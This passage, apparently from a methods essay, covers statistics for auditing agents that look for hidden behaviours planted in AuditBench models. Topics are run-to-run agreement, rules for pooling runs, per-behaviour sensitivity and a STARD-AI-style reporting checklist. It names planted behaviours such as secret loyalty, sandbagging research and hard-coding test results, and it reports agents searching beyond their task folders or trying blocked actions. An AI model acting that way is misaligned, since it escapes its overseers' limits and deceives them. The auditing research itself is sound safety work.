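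Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.5 poor, and suggest using ICC to choose between agents of similar accuracy. This makes sense for an agent that will attempt each task once, because a higher ICC means more predictable results. For an auditor that will run many times, a lower ICC can be better. The steady auditor has a perfect ICC but will never find seven of the behaviours, while the erratic one has the worst possible ICC but finds nearly all of them in five runs.

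Estimates from a few runs also need a correction for chance. If the erratic auditor examines each model twice, it will by luck succeed both times on some models and neither time on others. The observed success rates will then vary between models with a variance of about 0.125, giving an estimated ICC of 0.5 when the true value is 0. To correct for this, researchers divide the variance within models by the number of runs (here 0.25 / 2 = 0.125) and subtract the result from the observed variance between models.

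### One behaviour under five sets of tools

One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. It learned this behaviour, called Anti-AI-Regulation, from documents and then learned to imitate conversations that contained no confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent on this model 16 times with each set of tools. In the table, agreement is the share of each set's 120 possible pairs of runs that had the same result. The last column assumes that the observed success rate is the true one.

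| Tools | Successful runs | Agreement between runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 of 16 | 0.88 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 of 16 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Activation oracles | 14 of 16 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 15 of 16 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Text completion with a helper model | 15 of 16 | 0.88 | 2 |

An activation oracle is a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Prefilling forces the target model to begin its answer with a given phrase. The helper model writes many such phrases.

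Chat alone and the two best tools have the same agreement, because steady failure agrees as well as steady success. An agreement figure is therefore uninformative without the success rate beside it. (Counting pairs gives 0.47 for eight successes, slightly less than the 0.50 from the formula, because no run is paired with itself.)

The runs with sparse autoencoders, eight of which succeeded, probably differed in their results because of what the agent did with the clues it found. The tool returns features from a fixed set of 50 prompts, including features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, so every run could obtain much the same clues. In successful runs, the agent followed them up by questioning the model about AI policy. Better instructions for following up clues might help more here than a better tool.

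Sixteen runs are enough to distinguish a success rate of 1 in 16 from one of 15 in 16, but they give an imprecise estimate of a low rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 1 success in 16 runs is 0.2% to 30%. If the true rate is at the upper end of that interval, nine runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. If it is at the lower end, the same chance requires nearly 1,900 runs.

### Stable totals and rare flags

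A study's pooled results can be stable even when its auditor is erratic on individual cases. *ReproRepo* (2026) describes AI agents that search the code accompanying published research for obstacles to reproducing it. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of the pooled rates was at most 2.7 percentage points, and usually below 1.5. This supports the paper's comparisons between agents, but it does not show that the agents found the same problems each time. If an auditor flagged each of 1,000 models at random with probability one half, its pooled rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, but any two runs on the same model would agree only half the time.

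High raw agreement can also mislead when one result is rare. Suppose an auditor flags 1% of models in every run, but picks them at random each time. Two runs would agree on 98% of models (0.99² + 0.01²), nearly always because both passed the model, and the chance-corrected agreement would be 0. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), language models audited whether instructions were followed, and raw agreement on eight questions never fell below 97% over 5 to 30 repetitions. Yet on one question with 99.8% agreement, Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for many raters, was only 0.58.

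Kappa can be low even for a good auditor, because a few disagreements are enough to pull it down when nearly every case gets the same verdict. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.996 for the same answers. The ICC is also low whenever all the models in a test set are about equally hard, however well the agent performs. Researchers should therefore publish the number of successes and runs for every model, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. Sheshadri and colleagues publish the success rate for each model with each tool.

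### Rules for combining runs

Running an audit five times requires a rule for combining the five results into one. The next table applies several rules to four models. Three are affected, with detection probabilities equal to the rates for chat alone, sparse autoencoders and the best tools in the Anti-AI-Regulation example. The fourth is clean, with an assumed 5% chance of a false alarm on each run.

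| Flag the model if | Affected, 6% per run | Affected, 50% per run | Affected, 94% per run | Clean, 5% per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five runs flags it | 28% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 23% |
| At least two flag it | 3% | 81% | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| At least three flag it | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| All five flag it | Under 0.1% | 3% | 72% | Under 0.1% |

A majority vote makes the agent's usual verdict on a model more likely. It removes almost all the remaining misses on the easy model, but also nearly every chance of catching the hard one. Flagging a model if any run raises an alarm is the only rule in the table that helps much with hard cases, but it also flags almost a quarter of clean models. No rule can do well when the agent flags affected and clean models at nearly the same rate (6% and 5%).

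In a naming audit, a developer can also require two runs to describe the same behaviour. This removes many false alarms if the agent invents a different problem each time, but not those that recur, such as the claims about keeping users engaged that Prasanna and colleagues obtained from a model with no planted behaviour.

The investigator agent built by Bricken and colleagues shows how much harder it is to combine reports than to combine yes-or-no results. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so fresh starts were a natural remedy. Its success rate was 13% for single runs and 42% when an outer agent pooled the findings of several. Boyer gives the number of pooled reports as ten, chosen at random. Ten independent runs at 13% would contain at least one correct answer about 75% of the time:

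1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The gap between 75% and 42% suggests that the outer agent often had a correct report and did not recognise it. On average, only 1.3 of the ten reports would be correct. The comparison is rough because the outer agent could also have pieced together an answer from several incomplete reports. A study that uses pooling should give three figures: the success rate of single runs, the share of pools that contain a correct report, and the success rate of the final answer. Together they show whether the agent needs to improve its investigations or its choice among the reports.

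The 42% also comes from a game with no clean models, where extra runs can only help. If each run passes a clean model 95% of the time and one alarm is enough to flag a model, only 60% of clean models will remain unflagged after ten runs (0.95¹⁰). Keeping that figure at 95% would require each run to have a specificity of about 99.5%.

The 60% figure holds only if every clean model is equally likely to cause a false alarm. If the agent instead always flags the same 5% of clean models, perhaps because of some harmless oddity, ten runs flag no more models than one, and the figure stays at 95%. Most agents will fall between 60% and 95%, and repeated audits of clean models are the only way to find out where.

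The formula also overstates the benefit of repeated runs when it is applied to an average detection rate. AuditBench's best tool has an average detection rate of 58%, so the formula predicts that at least one of two runs would find the behaviour in 82% of models (1 − 0.42²). But the tool's rate is about 85% for document-trained models and 31% for models trained by demonstration, and applying the formula to each group before averaging gives 75%. Even this is too high if some models within each group are harder than others, because extra runs add little for models that the agent nearly always or nearly never gets right. Researchers should apply the formula to each model and then average, or test the rule on stored runs.

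### Different auditors and repeated clean results

An agent has the same blind spots each time it repeats an audit, so a developer may do better with a mixture of agents. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tested such a mixture on the related task of finding faults in benchmarks for AI agents. Five models from three companies checked 50 biology tasks in which human experts had identified 24 faults. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly matched 13 (54%). Together, the five models matched 20 (83%).

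Given their individual success rates, the five models would together have found about 95% of the faults if their misses had been unrelated. They found fewer because some faults were hard for all of them. Part of the panel's gain may come from having five attempts. To isolate the benefit of mixing models, researchers would have to compare the panel with five runs of the best model, at a setting that lets its answers vary.

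The combined list contained 383 findings, compared with 66 from Opus 4.6 alone. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that matched none of the experts' faults, which took less than an hour. They judged 24 of these to be strong signs of further problems, and removing duplicates left five distinct problems. A reader can quickly check a reported fault in a short program by looking at the cited lines, but checking a claim about a model's hidden behaviour may take new experiments.

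Mixing tools can help for the same reason. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of Petri conversations, it did slightly worse overall than with chat alone but was good at finding different behaviours. Two agents with the same pooled rate are therefore more useful together if they succeed on different models, and readers can see this only if a study reports which models each agent got right.

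A single round that finds few defects is a poor reason to stop repeating an audit. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) describes nine rounds in which Claude agents looked for inconsistencies in the written instructions of a system with seven AI agents. The rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, so the fifth found eight after the fourth had found only two. Calboreanu recommends continuing until two full rounds in a row find nothing. The counts do not measure run-to-run agreement, because Calboreanu corrected defects between rounds and widened the checks along the way.

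Two clean runs are still weak evidence against problems that the auditor rarely finds. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found the Anti-AI-Regulation behaviour in about 6% of runs. At that rate, two runs would both miss it 88% of the time (0.94²). How many clean runs a developer should require depends on how likely the auditor is to find the hardest problem the developer wants to rule out.

### Where the variation comes from

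Several factors can make a second audit differ from the first, and a plain rerun varies only some of them. To measure each factor's effect, researchers have to vary it while keeping the others fixed.

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Random choices by the agent, its helper models and the target model | Repeat the audit with the same settings |
| Starting instructions | Reword the instructions without changing the task |
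| Auditor model and version | Give several models the same tools and instructions |
| Grader | Grade the same stored reports again, with the same grader and with others |
| Training of the target model | Train the organism again from a new random starting point and audit each copy |

Language models choose their words partly at random. Setting a parameter called the temperature to zero can reduce the randomness, but earlier work reviewed in *MARO* (2026) found that answers can vary even under settings meant to prevent it. Graders' verdicts can vary too. Suppressing the randomness would also hide the variation that a user of the agent will encounter.

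In long tasks, small differences can build up until one run succeeds and another fails. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied an agent that had to find and operate specialised scientific models, for example to use images to estimate the distances of galaxies. They tested 432 combinations of instructions, model size, time limit and other settings on each of four tasks, with five runs each. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs produced an answer in time and others did not. The share was 18% for astronomy questions and 72% for predicting the structure of RNA molecules. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that a reliable comparison of two configurations takes about five runs of each.

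They also found that the information the agent received at the start mattered more than model size or the time limit. If instructions have a similar effect on audits, a study that repeats one set of instructions 16 times may give precise figures for that wording but little evidence about results with another developer's wording.

Grader errors can make a consistent auditor look inconsistent. Suppose an auditor writes the same correct report every time and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of reports at random. Two runs would then appear to agree only 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Grading stored reports a second time reveals the grader's inconsistency without rerunning the agent. Different graders may also disagree. Tu and colleagues had three judges compare the panel's findings with the experts' faults. The judges agreed on 20 of the 24 faults when only exact matches counted, and on 23 when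 partial matches counted too.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe software from the UK AI Security Institute that records the agreement between repeated verdicts on transcripts of long agent runs. They note that checking whether the verdicts are correct still requires known answers, usually from human experts.

Variation from training is the most expensive to measure and is easy to overlook. AuditBench has only one model for each behaviour and combination of training methods. If that model is hard to audit, the cause may be the training methods or chance variation in that training run. Auditing the same model sixteen times cannot separate these explanations. Training a few of the models two or three times would show how much models trained the same way differ.

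### How many runs to make

More runs make the success rate for each model more dependable. If *R* is the chance-corrected agreement between single runs, the corresponding figure for averages of *n* runs is:

reliability of the average = *nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*)

When *R* is 0.30, as it is for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, five runs give a reliability of 0.68 and seven give 0.75. For AuditBench's best tool, the difference between models trained on documents and models trained on demonstrations alone gives an *R* of about 0.3, and differences within each group can only raise it. Sixteen runs per model therefore give a reliability of at least 0.87, which is more than enough to rank the models by difficulty.

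Extra models usually improve the estimate of the pooled rate more than extra runs do. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 runs, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Spreading the runs over 100 tasks, four runs each, gives a standard error 68% lower than making 40 runs on each of ten tasks. Auditing researchers can only partly follow this advice, because a new model organism costs far more than another run on an existing one. They also need at least two runs per model to measure agreement.

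Even this is difficult when audits are long. According to Boyer, one run of the investigator takes three to eight hours, so ten runs on each of 56 models would take between 1,680 and 4,480 hours of agent time. Researchers could save time by auditing every model twice and then repeating the audit many times on a smaller set of models, chosen at random before anyone has seen the results. If they repeat only the audits that failed, and count a model as detected once any run succeeds, the detection rate can rise but not fall.

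Medicine has a separate reporting guideline for this kind of work, the 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Researchers following it report how many raters, subjects and repeated ratings they used, whether the ratings were independent, and how uncertain the estimates are. For an auditing agent, independence depends partly on whether a run can read files left by earlier runs. The AuditBench agent keeps a research log and a folder of suspected behaviours, and a run that could read the previous run's files would tend to reach the same conclusions, even if they were wrong.

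## Reporting sensitivity for each hidden behaviour

Sixteen runs give a fairly dependable success rate for one model, but a pooled detection rate averages those rates over every behaviour in the study, which hides the differences between behaviours. Newborn screening laboratories test a few drops of a baby's blood for dozens of rare diseases. They report each disease separately because each needs its own treatment and the test detects some better than others. A panel that catches 90% of sick babies overall might still miss every case of one disease. The sensitivity of an audit for 14 hidden behaviours can vary just as much from one behaviour to the next.

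### Plain chat and Petri on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent on AuditBench's 56 models with chat alone, and again with chat plus Petri's results. For each model, they ran Petri three times on each of 106 seed instructions and kept the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour. The agent could read the judge's summaries of these transcripts and open any transcript in full.

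Petri appears to have made the agent slightly worse overall, since it succeeded in 30.9% of runs with the summaries and 35.5% without them. The effect differed widely between two behaviours, each planted in four models and therefore audited 64 times. With the summaries, the success rate rose for one and fell for the other.

| Behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 (27%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
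| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 (94%) | 37 of 64 (58%) |
| The other 12 behaviours | about 241 of 768 (31%) | about 199 of 768 (26%) |
| All 14 behaviours | about 318 of 896 (35.5%) | about 277 of 896 (30.9%) |

The counts in the last two rows follow from the pooled rates. The tools had nearly the same number of successes on the two named behaviours combined, with 77 and 78 in 128 runs. But adding Petri more than doubled the detection rate for excessive deference to users and reduced detections of the animal welfare behaviour by more than a third.

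Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri helps with behaviours that emerge over several turns, which single questions don't reliably bring out. Petri's standard seed instructions mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so animal welfare presumably seldom comes up. The auditing agent also relied too heavily on Petri's summaries and explored less on its own, so it missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

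The 35.5% for chat alone is an average of very high and very low rates. In their blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues explain that flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding appear in nearly every response, so the agent identifies them reliably. Contextual Optimism (praise reserved for Anthropic researchers), Data Poisoning and Secret Loyalty often don't appear at all in response to ordinary questions.

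If the agent found the three easy behaviours in roughly 90% of runs, they and animal welfare would account for about 233 of the 318 successes. Deference accounts for another 17, which would leave 68 for the other nine behaviours, or 12% of their 576 runs. The pooled rate of 35.5% would then be close to the true rate for hardly any behaviour.

Some of the behaviours that chat misses are easy to find with the right tool. In an earlier version of the paper, one tool had the target model write the user's messages as well as its own. The agent used it to find Contextual Optimism in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in all 16 on one trained on demonstrations. The target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how it treated people from different companies. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour. In the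 current version, this tool's pooled rate is 53.2%, below the 58.0% for text completion, so a developer choosing by pooled rates would not choose it.

### What 88% and seven out of ten leave out

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built an evaluation agent that writes tests for known behaviours, and it succeeded in 88% of runs. VentureBeat reported five runs on each of the ten models, so 44 of the 50 runs succeeded and six failed. According to *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software vendor Maxim AI, the failures were concentrated in three of the subtlest behaviours.

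If all six failures fell on those three behaviours, the agent succeeded in all 35 runs on the other seven and in only 9 of 15 on these. With the same overall rate of 88%, the agent could have succeeded on the worst of the three in as few as one of five runs (if the failures split 4, 1 and 1) or as many as three of five (if they split 2, 2 and 2).

VentureBeat reports that the agent had trouble with self-promotion, deliberate underperformance on research, and hard-coding the expected test results. The last two would be serious in a model that writes a company's code or does its safety research. An average that gives them the same weight as flattery therefore makes the agent look more useful to such a company than it is.

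Self-promotion differs because AuditBench's agent identifies it easily through chat. A behaviour can be easy to notice but hard to build a test for, perhaps because ordinary models also promote themselves a little. Difficulty therefore depends on both the behaviour and the audit, so a list of "hard behaviours" from one study may not hold for another agent.

The breadth-first red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. This result counts behaviours instead of runs, so a behaviour that surfaced in one transcript would count the same as one that surfaced in 40. With only ten yes-or-no results, the exact 95% interval for the agent's success rate on similar behaviours is 35% to 93%. The result would also be seven of ten whether the agent missed the three most harmful behaviours or the three mildest, so anyone who quotes it should name the ones it missed.

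### Low rates caused by weak planting

An agent may score badly on a behaviour because the model rarely shows it. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen 3 14B, using two criteria. On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than 50% of the time. The lower end of the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and the original Qwen model's also had to be above 20 percentage points.

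Only seven of the 13 passed. The researchers' method of confirming a suspected behaviour by brief training then worked on all seven, so this result applies to clearly planted behaviours. If they had included the other six, a failure could have meant either that the method was weak or that the behaviour was nearly absent.

The main AuditBench models are built on Llama and may be better. Sheshadri and colleagues established that all of them show their behaviour more than the original model does, but this is a weaker standard than the one Kane and colleagues set. A table of results by behaviour should therefore include a column for how often each model showed its behaviour when prompted to. A sensitivity of 10% is a failure of the auditor if the model shows its behaviour in 90% of suitable conversations, but it may be a respectable result if the model shows it in only 5%.

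### Why 896 runs are not 896 observations

Breaking results down by behaviour leaves fewer runs behind each figure, and repeated runs on the same model are not independent. If a model is hard to audit, most of 16 runs on it will fail, so each extra run adds less information than a run on a new model would.

Statisticians call this clustering. They express its cost as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate:

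effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

In this formula, *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per model, and *r* is the correlation between runs on the same model, which is the chance-corrected agreement used to compare repeated audits. For one set of tools on AuditBench, with *r* at 0.5:

896 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) = 896 / 8.5 ≈ 105

The next table shows what this does to the pooled rate for chat alone.

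| Correlation *r* | Effective sample size | 95% interval around 35.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (runs unrelated) | 896 | 32% to 39% |
| 0.3 | 163 | 28% to 43% |
| 0.5 | 105 | 26% to 45% |
| 1 (all 16 runs identical) | 56 | 23% to 48% |

An *r* of 0.5 is realistic for chat alone. The earlier rough split, with four behaviours at 90% or more and nine at about 12%, gives an *r* of 0.54 before counting differences between models with the same behaviour.

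At this correlation, much of the computing time adds little precision. Eight runs per model instead of 16 would give an effective sample size of about 100 instead of 105, and no number of runs on these 56 models could raise it above 112 (56 / 0.5).

The effect is more serious for a single behaviour. With Petri's summaries, the agent found deference in 41 of 64 runs, and a standard formula that treats the runs as independent gives an interval of 52% to 75%. But those runs used only four models. At *r* = 0.5, the effective sample size is 7.5 and the interval widens to between 31% and 88%.

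A study should also print the success count for each of the four models next to the total. The 41 successes could be split 11, 10, 10 and 10, which would mean the agent does moderately well however the behaviour was planted. They could also be split 16, 16, 9 and 0, which would mean it fails every time on one combination of training methods.

### Resampling by model and by behaviour

The right interval depends on what the reader wants to predict.

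| Question | What varies | Independent units in AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if someone repeated the audits on the same models? | Runs | 896 runs |
| How would the agent do on new models with these behaviours? | Models | 56 models, four for each behaviour |
| How would it do on new behaviours? | Behaviours | 14 behaviours |

For the same 56 models, the interval of 32% to 39% is adequate, and even slightly too wide. The other two questions need a method that accounts for the clusters. A common choice is the *bootstrap*, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the original one. Kane and colleagues used a bootstrap interval for their second criterion.

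To resample by model, a program draws four models at random, with replacement, from the four that have a given behaviour, so a model can appear more than once or not at all. Each time the program draws a model, it includes all 16 of that model's runs. It does the same for the other behaviours and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Drawing individual runs instead would break up the clusters and produce the narrow interval again.

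To resample by behaviour, the program draws 14 behaviours with replacement from the original 14 and keeps all 64 runs for each one. A typical sample is missing about five behaviours, so the variation in the rate across samples shows how much it depends on which behaviours the researchers included. When the study compares two tools, the program should use the same samples for both, because the study tested both on the same models.

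The bootstrap understates the standard error of an average when there are few clusters, by about 4% with 14 behaviours and 13% with four models. Results for a single behaviour should therefore be reported with a wider interval or simply as the four counts.

A conclusion can change depending on whether runs or behaviours are the unit of analysis. The agent did 4.6 percentage points better with chat alone than with Petri. If all runs were independent, the 95% interval for this lead would be 0.2 to 8.9 points, and a paper could report that Petri significantly harms the agent. But Petri led by 37.5 points on deference and trailed by 35.9 on animal welfare and by an average of 5.5 on the other 12 behaviours. With behaviours as the unit, the interval would be −4 to 13 points even if Petri trailed by exactly 5.5 on each of those 12, which would make it as narrow as possible. The study therefore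 cannot show which would work better on a fifteenth behaviour.

Fourteen behaviours are few for such a prediction, even when the results are perfect. An agent that found all 14 every time could still miss as many as 19% of behaviours of the same kind, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/14)). It is also an assumption that other behaviours are of the same kind, because researchers chose the 14 rather than drawing them at random from the faults that real models develop.

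*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, raises a similar objection to the earlier auditing games. With only a handful of hand-built models, nobody can tell whether a tool worked because it is generally good or because of how one model was made. AuditBench largely solves this problem for training methods because it combines each method with every behaviour. It would need more behaviours to support claims about hidden behaviours in general, and more runs or copies of the existing 14 would not help.

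### Averages, worst cases and severity

Readers will still want a single number, and there are several ways to calculate one. A pooled rate weights every run equally. A *macro-average* weights every behaviour equally, by averaging the rates for the individual behaviours. The two are equal in AuditBench because every behaviour has 64 runs. They differ when some behaviours have more models than others, which easily happens when researchers drop weakly planted models. At the rates found in AuditBench, chat alone would have a pooled rate of 83% but a macro-average of 60% in a study with ten animal welfare models and two deference models.

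The macro-average is the better default because a study cannot raise it by including many copies of an easy behaviour. It still hides trade-offs. For example, chat and Petri have macro-averages of 60% and 61% across deference and animal welfare.

A *worst-behaviour figure* reports the lowest detection rate for any behaviour. It suits a developer who needs assurance that no behaviour on the list will go undetected, and on these two behaviours it favours Petri, with 58% against 27%. However, chance tends to push the figure below the true lowest rate. If an agent finds each of 14 behaviours exactly half the time, and researchers audit one model of each 16 times, the lowest of the 14 results will be about 29% on average. Adding a behaviour can also lower the figure but never raise it, which puts thorough studies at a disadvantage. Researchers can correct the first problem with a fresh set of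 runs on the worst behaviour. For the second, they can report how many behaviours fall below a fixed level, such as 50%.

*Severity weighting* gives more weight to behaviours that would do more harm:

weighted sensitivity = (weight 1 × sensitivity 1) + (weight 2 × sensitivity 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. With only deference and animal welfare in the calculation, they decide which tool looks better:

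| Weight on deference | Weight on animal welfare | Chat alone | Chat and Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 63% |

The weights are judgements about harm, and they depend on how the model will be used. Excessive deference matters more in a medical adviser than in a program that sorts invoices. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe Bloom, a tool that measures how often and how severely a model shows a behaviour chosen by a researcher, across many generated scenarios. Such measurements can inform part of the judgement, but someone still has to decide how much worse a hidden political loyalty is than flattery.

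Researchers should choose weights before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any tool rank first. They should also publish the unweighted rate for each behaviour so that a hospital and an invoicing company can each apply their own weights.

### Are small cells too noisy to publish?

One could object that rates based on four models, or on 16 runs of one model, are so imprecise that publishing them does more harm than good, because readers will treat a result like 3 in 16 as the agent's true rate and base later work on it.

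AuditBench in effect provides a test of this. Both the earlier and current versions of the paper give results for the model that is sceptical of AI regulation and was trained on documents and then by imitation. Sheshadri and colleagues did not retrain this model, because the correction of the KTO data did not affect it, but they did repeat the audits.

| Tools | Earlier version | Current version |
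|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracles | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The result for sparse autoencoders rose from 19% to 50%. If the agent's settings stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. So the objection that a single cell can change a lot is correct. But the difference that would affect a developer's choice of tool, the large one between chat and activation oracles, barely changed. The reversal between chat and Petri is also too large to be explained by chance variation between runs, at least for the eight models involved.

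The pooled rate rests on the same few models per behaviour, so leaving out the small cells would not strengthen the evidence. It would only make the shortage of models harder to notice, because the number of runs is large. Published counts also let later researchers combine studies. Three studies with four deference models each would together give a usable estimate for deference, but only if each had reported its counts for that behaviour.

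The main danger is selective reading. If two equally good tools are compared on 14 behaviours at the usual 5% significance level, the probability is about 51% that at least one behaviour will show a significant difference by chance. Researchers can limit this danger by publishing the results for every behaviour, including the unremarkable ones, and by naming in advance the few comparisons they intend to draw conclusions from.

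They can also print a steadier estimate next to the raw counts by pulling each rate towards the average, and pulling hardest where there are few runs. If the evaluation agent succeeded in one of five runs on some behaviour, the raw rate would be 20%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, five runs have a reliability of 0.83, and the adjusted estimate is:

0.83 × 20% + 0.17 × 88% ≈ 31%

This adjustment reduces the influence of a few unlucky runs, but it assumes that the behaviour resembles the others. An unusually subtle behaviour may have a true detection rate of 20% or less. The adjustment would then make the agent look better than it is on the behaviour it is most likely to miss.

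## A reporting checklist for auditing agents

Readers can take a low detection rate for one behaviour into account only if the study reports it. The same is true of false alarms on clean models, models that the researchers left out, and the number of guesses the agent had. STARD-AI is the closest medical reporting guideline for this purpose. It has 40 numbered items, some with several parts. Sounderajah and colleagues chose the items through a literature review, a survey of experts, and a consensus process with more than 240 participants.

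No such guideline for auditing agents appears to exist as of early December 2026, so the table below adapts STARD-AI. No panel of experts has voted on this adaptation. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for a study of programs that detect AI-written text, is a precedent for using the list on non-medical tests. It applies the items to research papers instead of patients.

### STARD-AI translated for audits

The left-hand column paraphrases *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* and gives its item numbers.

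| Medical item | Equivalent for an audit | Overstatement it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use of the test (3) | The decision that the audit informs, such as whether to release a model, and who acts on a flag | Presenting a comparison of tools as evidence about pre-release audits |
| How and where researchers found the cases (8–10) | Origin of the target models, the criterion for including them, and whether the study used all that met it | Passing off a rate on hand-picked models as a rate on all models |
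| Details of the test (15a) | Auditor model and version, date, tools, token budget, full instructions and any human part | Crediting "AI auditors" in general with one agent's result |
| Separation of development and test data (15b) | Models and behaviours used to tune the agent, with separate results for the rest | Counting success on familiar cases as success on new ones |
| Cut-offs, and whether researchers fixed them in advance (15c) | Rule for a positive result, number of guesses, and when the researchers chose them | Picking the rule that gives the best rate |
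| Reference standard (16a) | Evidence that affected models show the behaviour and clean ones do not, plus the grader's measured error rate | Counting the grader's mistakes as detections |
| Blinding (17a, 17b) | What the agent, the grader and any human auditor knew, and which files the agent could open | Crediting the agent with finding what it already had |
| Inconclusive results and missing data (19, 20) | Treatment of refusals, crashes and exhausted budgets | Raising the rate by dropping unfinished runs |
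| Sample size and the reason for it (22) | Separate numbers of affected models, clean models, behaviours and runs | Making a few models look like a large study |
| Flow of cases, as a diagram (24) | Models trained, excluded, audited and scored, with reasons for each loss | Removing hard cases without trace |
| Severity among people with the disease (26a) | How often each affected model shows the behaviour, and how often it confesses | Quoting success on blatant cases as general sensitivity |
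| Other conditions among people without the disease (26b) | Training history and harmless oddities of the clean models | Claiming high specificity from models that nobody would suspect |
| Time and treatment between test and reference standard (27) | Changes to the target model between the behaviour check and the audit | Scoring an audit against an outdated answer |
| Whether the cases represent the intended population (28) | Differences between the test models and those the agent will audit in practice | Applying a benchmark rate to a production model |
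| Cross-tabulation (30) | The four-cell table, in total and for each behaviour | Quoting sensitivity without false alarms |
| Estimates with intervals (31) | Intervals that allow for repeated runs on the same model | Giving a rate more precision than it has |
| Harm caused by the test (32) | Actions the agent took outside the audit environment | Calling an audit harmless when nobody checked |
| Stored and auditable outputs (40b) | Transcripts and grader verdicts for every run, and who may inspect them | Making claims that nobody can check |

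The checklist items on inconclusive and missing results matter because the way researchers handle these results can change a rate considerably. Suppose researchers plan 100 audits of affected models, and the agent succeeds in 30, fails in 50 and crashes in 20. The detection rate is 30% if they count crashes as misses and 37.5% (30 of 80) if they drop the crashed runs. The lower figure better describes what a developer gets from one audit, since a crashed audit finds nothing. If the report gives all three counts, readers can calculate either rate.

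Blinding is harder to guarantee for an agent than for a radiologist, because an agent may look for information where it wasn't told to look. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, had 200 AI agents each work through 18 tasks in a simulated workplace, and told them which files each task required. In 18% of the 3,600 tasks, the agent went beyond its assignment, for example by searching the system outside its task folder or trying something that the environment blocked. Seventy-two of the 200 agents did so at least once. If the answer key were on the same computer, an auditing agent that did this could read the planted behaviour from the key. AuditBench's instructions restrict the agent to files in its own working directory. A full report would also state whether software enforced that limit and whether anyone searched the logs for attempts to get round it.

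The items on disease severity and harm from the test matter more for audits than for other uses of AI, because planted behaviours vary in severity and an agent with access to tools can do damage. *AUDIT-AI* treats both items as not applicable, which is reasonable for a program that reads published papers.

### The minimum beside a headline rate

Many readers will see only the abstract or a news summary. Medicine has a separate STARD list for abstracts, and McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, stress how much abstracts alone can influence a reader. For auditing agents, six things belong next to any headline rate:

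- the rule for success
- the result on clean models
- the range across behaviours
- the rate for the hardest group of models
- the agreement between repeated runs
- the number of distinct models

"The agent finds the hidden behaviour in 58% of audits" is a fair short summary of AuditBench's best result, but it includes none of these items. Sheshadri and colleagues report much of the missing information elsewhere in their paper, and the next table shows how much of the checklist their results complete.

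| Minimum item | Available for the best tool | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for success | One of up to ten descriptions matches, according to a language model | How often the agent's first choice matches |
| Clean models | Nothing | The false-alarm rate |
| Range across behaviours | A chart of success rates for individual models | The highest and lowest behaviours, with counts |
| Hardest group | About 31% on the 28 models trained by demonstration | A stated rate for the 14 of these that also had KTO training |
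| Run-to-run agreement | A lower limit of about 65% | The actual figure |
| Distinct models | 56 models, 14 behaviours, one base model | Nothing |

The lower limit for agreement follows from the success rates of 84.6% on document-trained models and 31.5% on models trained by demonstration. If every model within a group were equally hard, two runs on the same model would agree this often:

document-trained: 0.846² + 0.154² ≈ 0.74

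trained by demonstration: 0.315² + 0.685² ≈ 0.57

The average is about 65%, and differences between models within a group can only raise it. Two runs on unrelated models would agree 51% of the time by chance.

Rewritten to this standard, the headline becomes:

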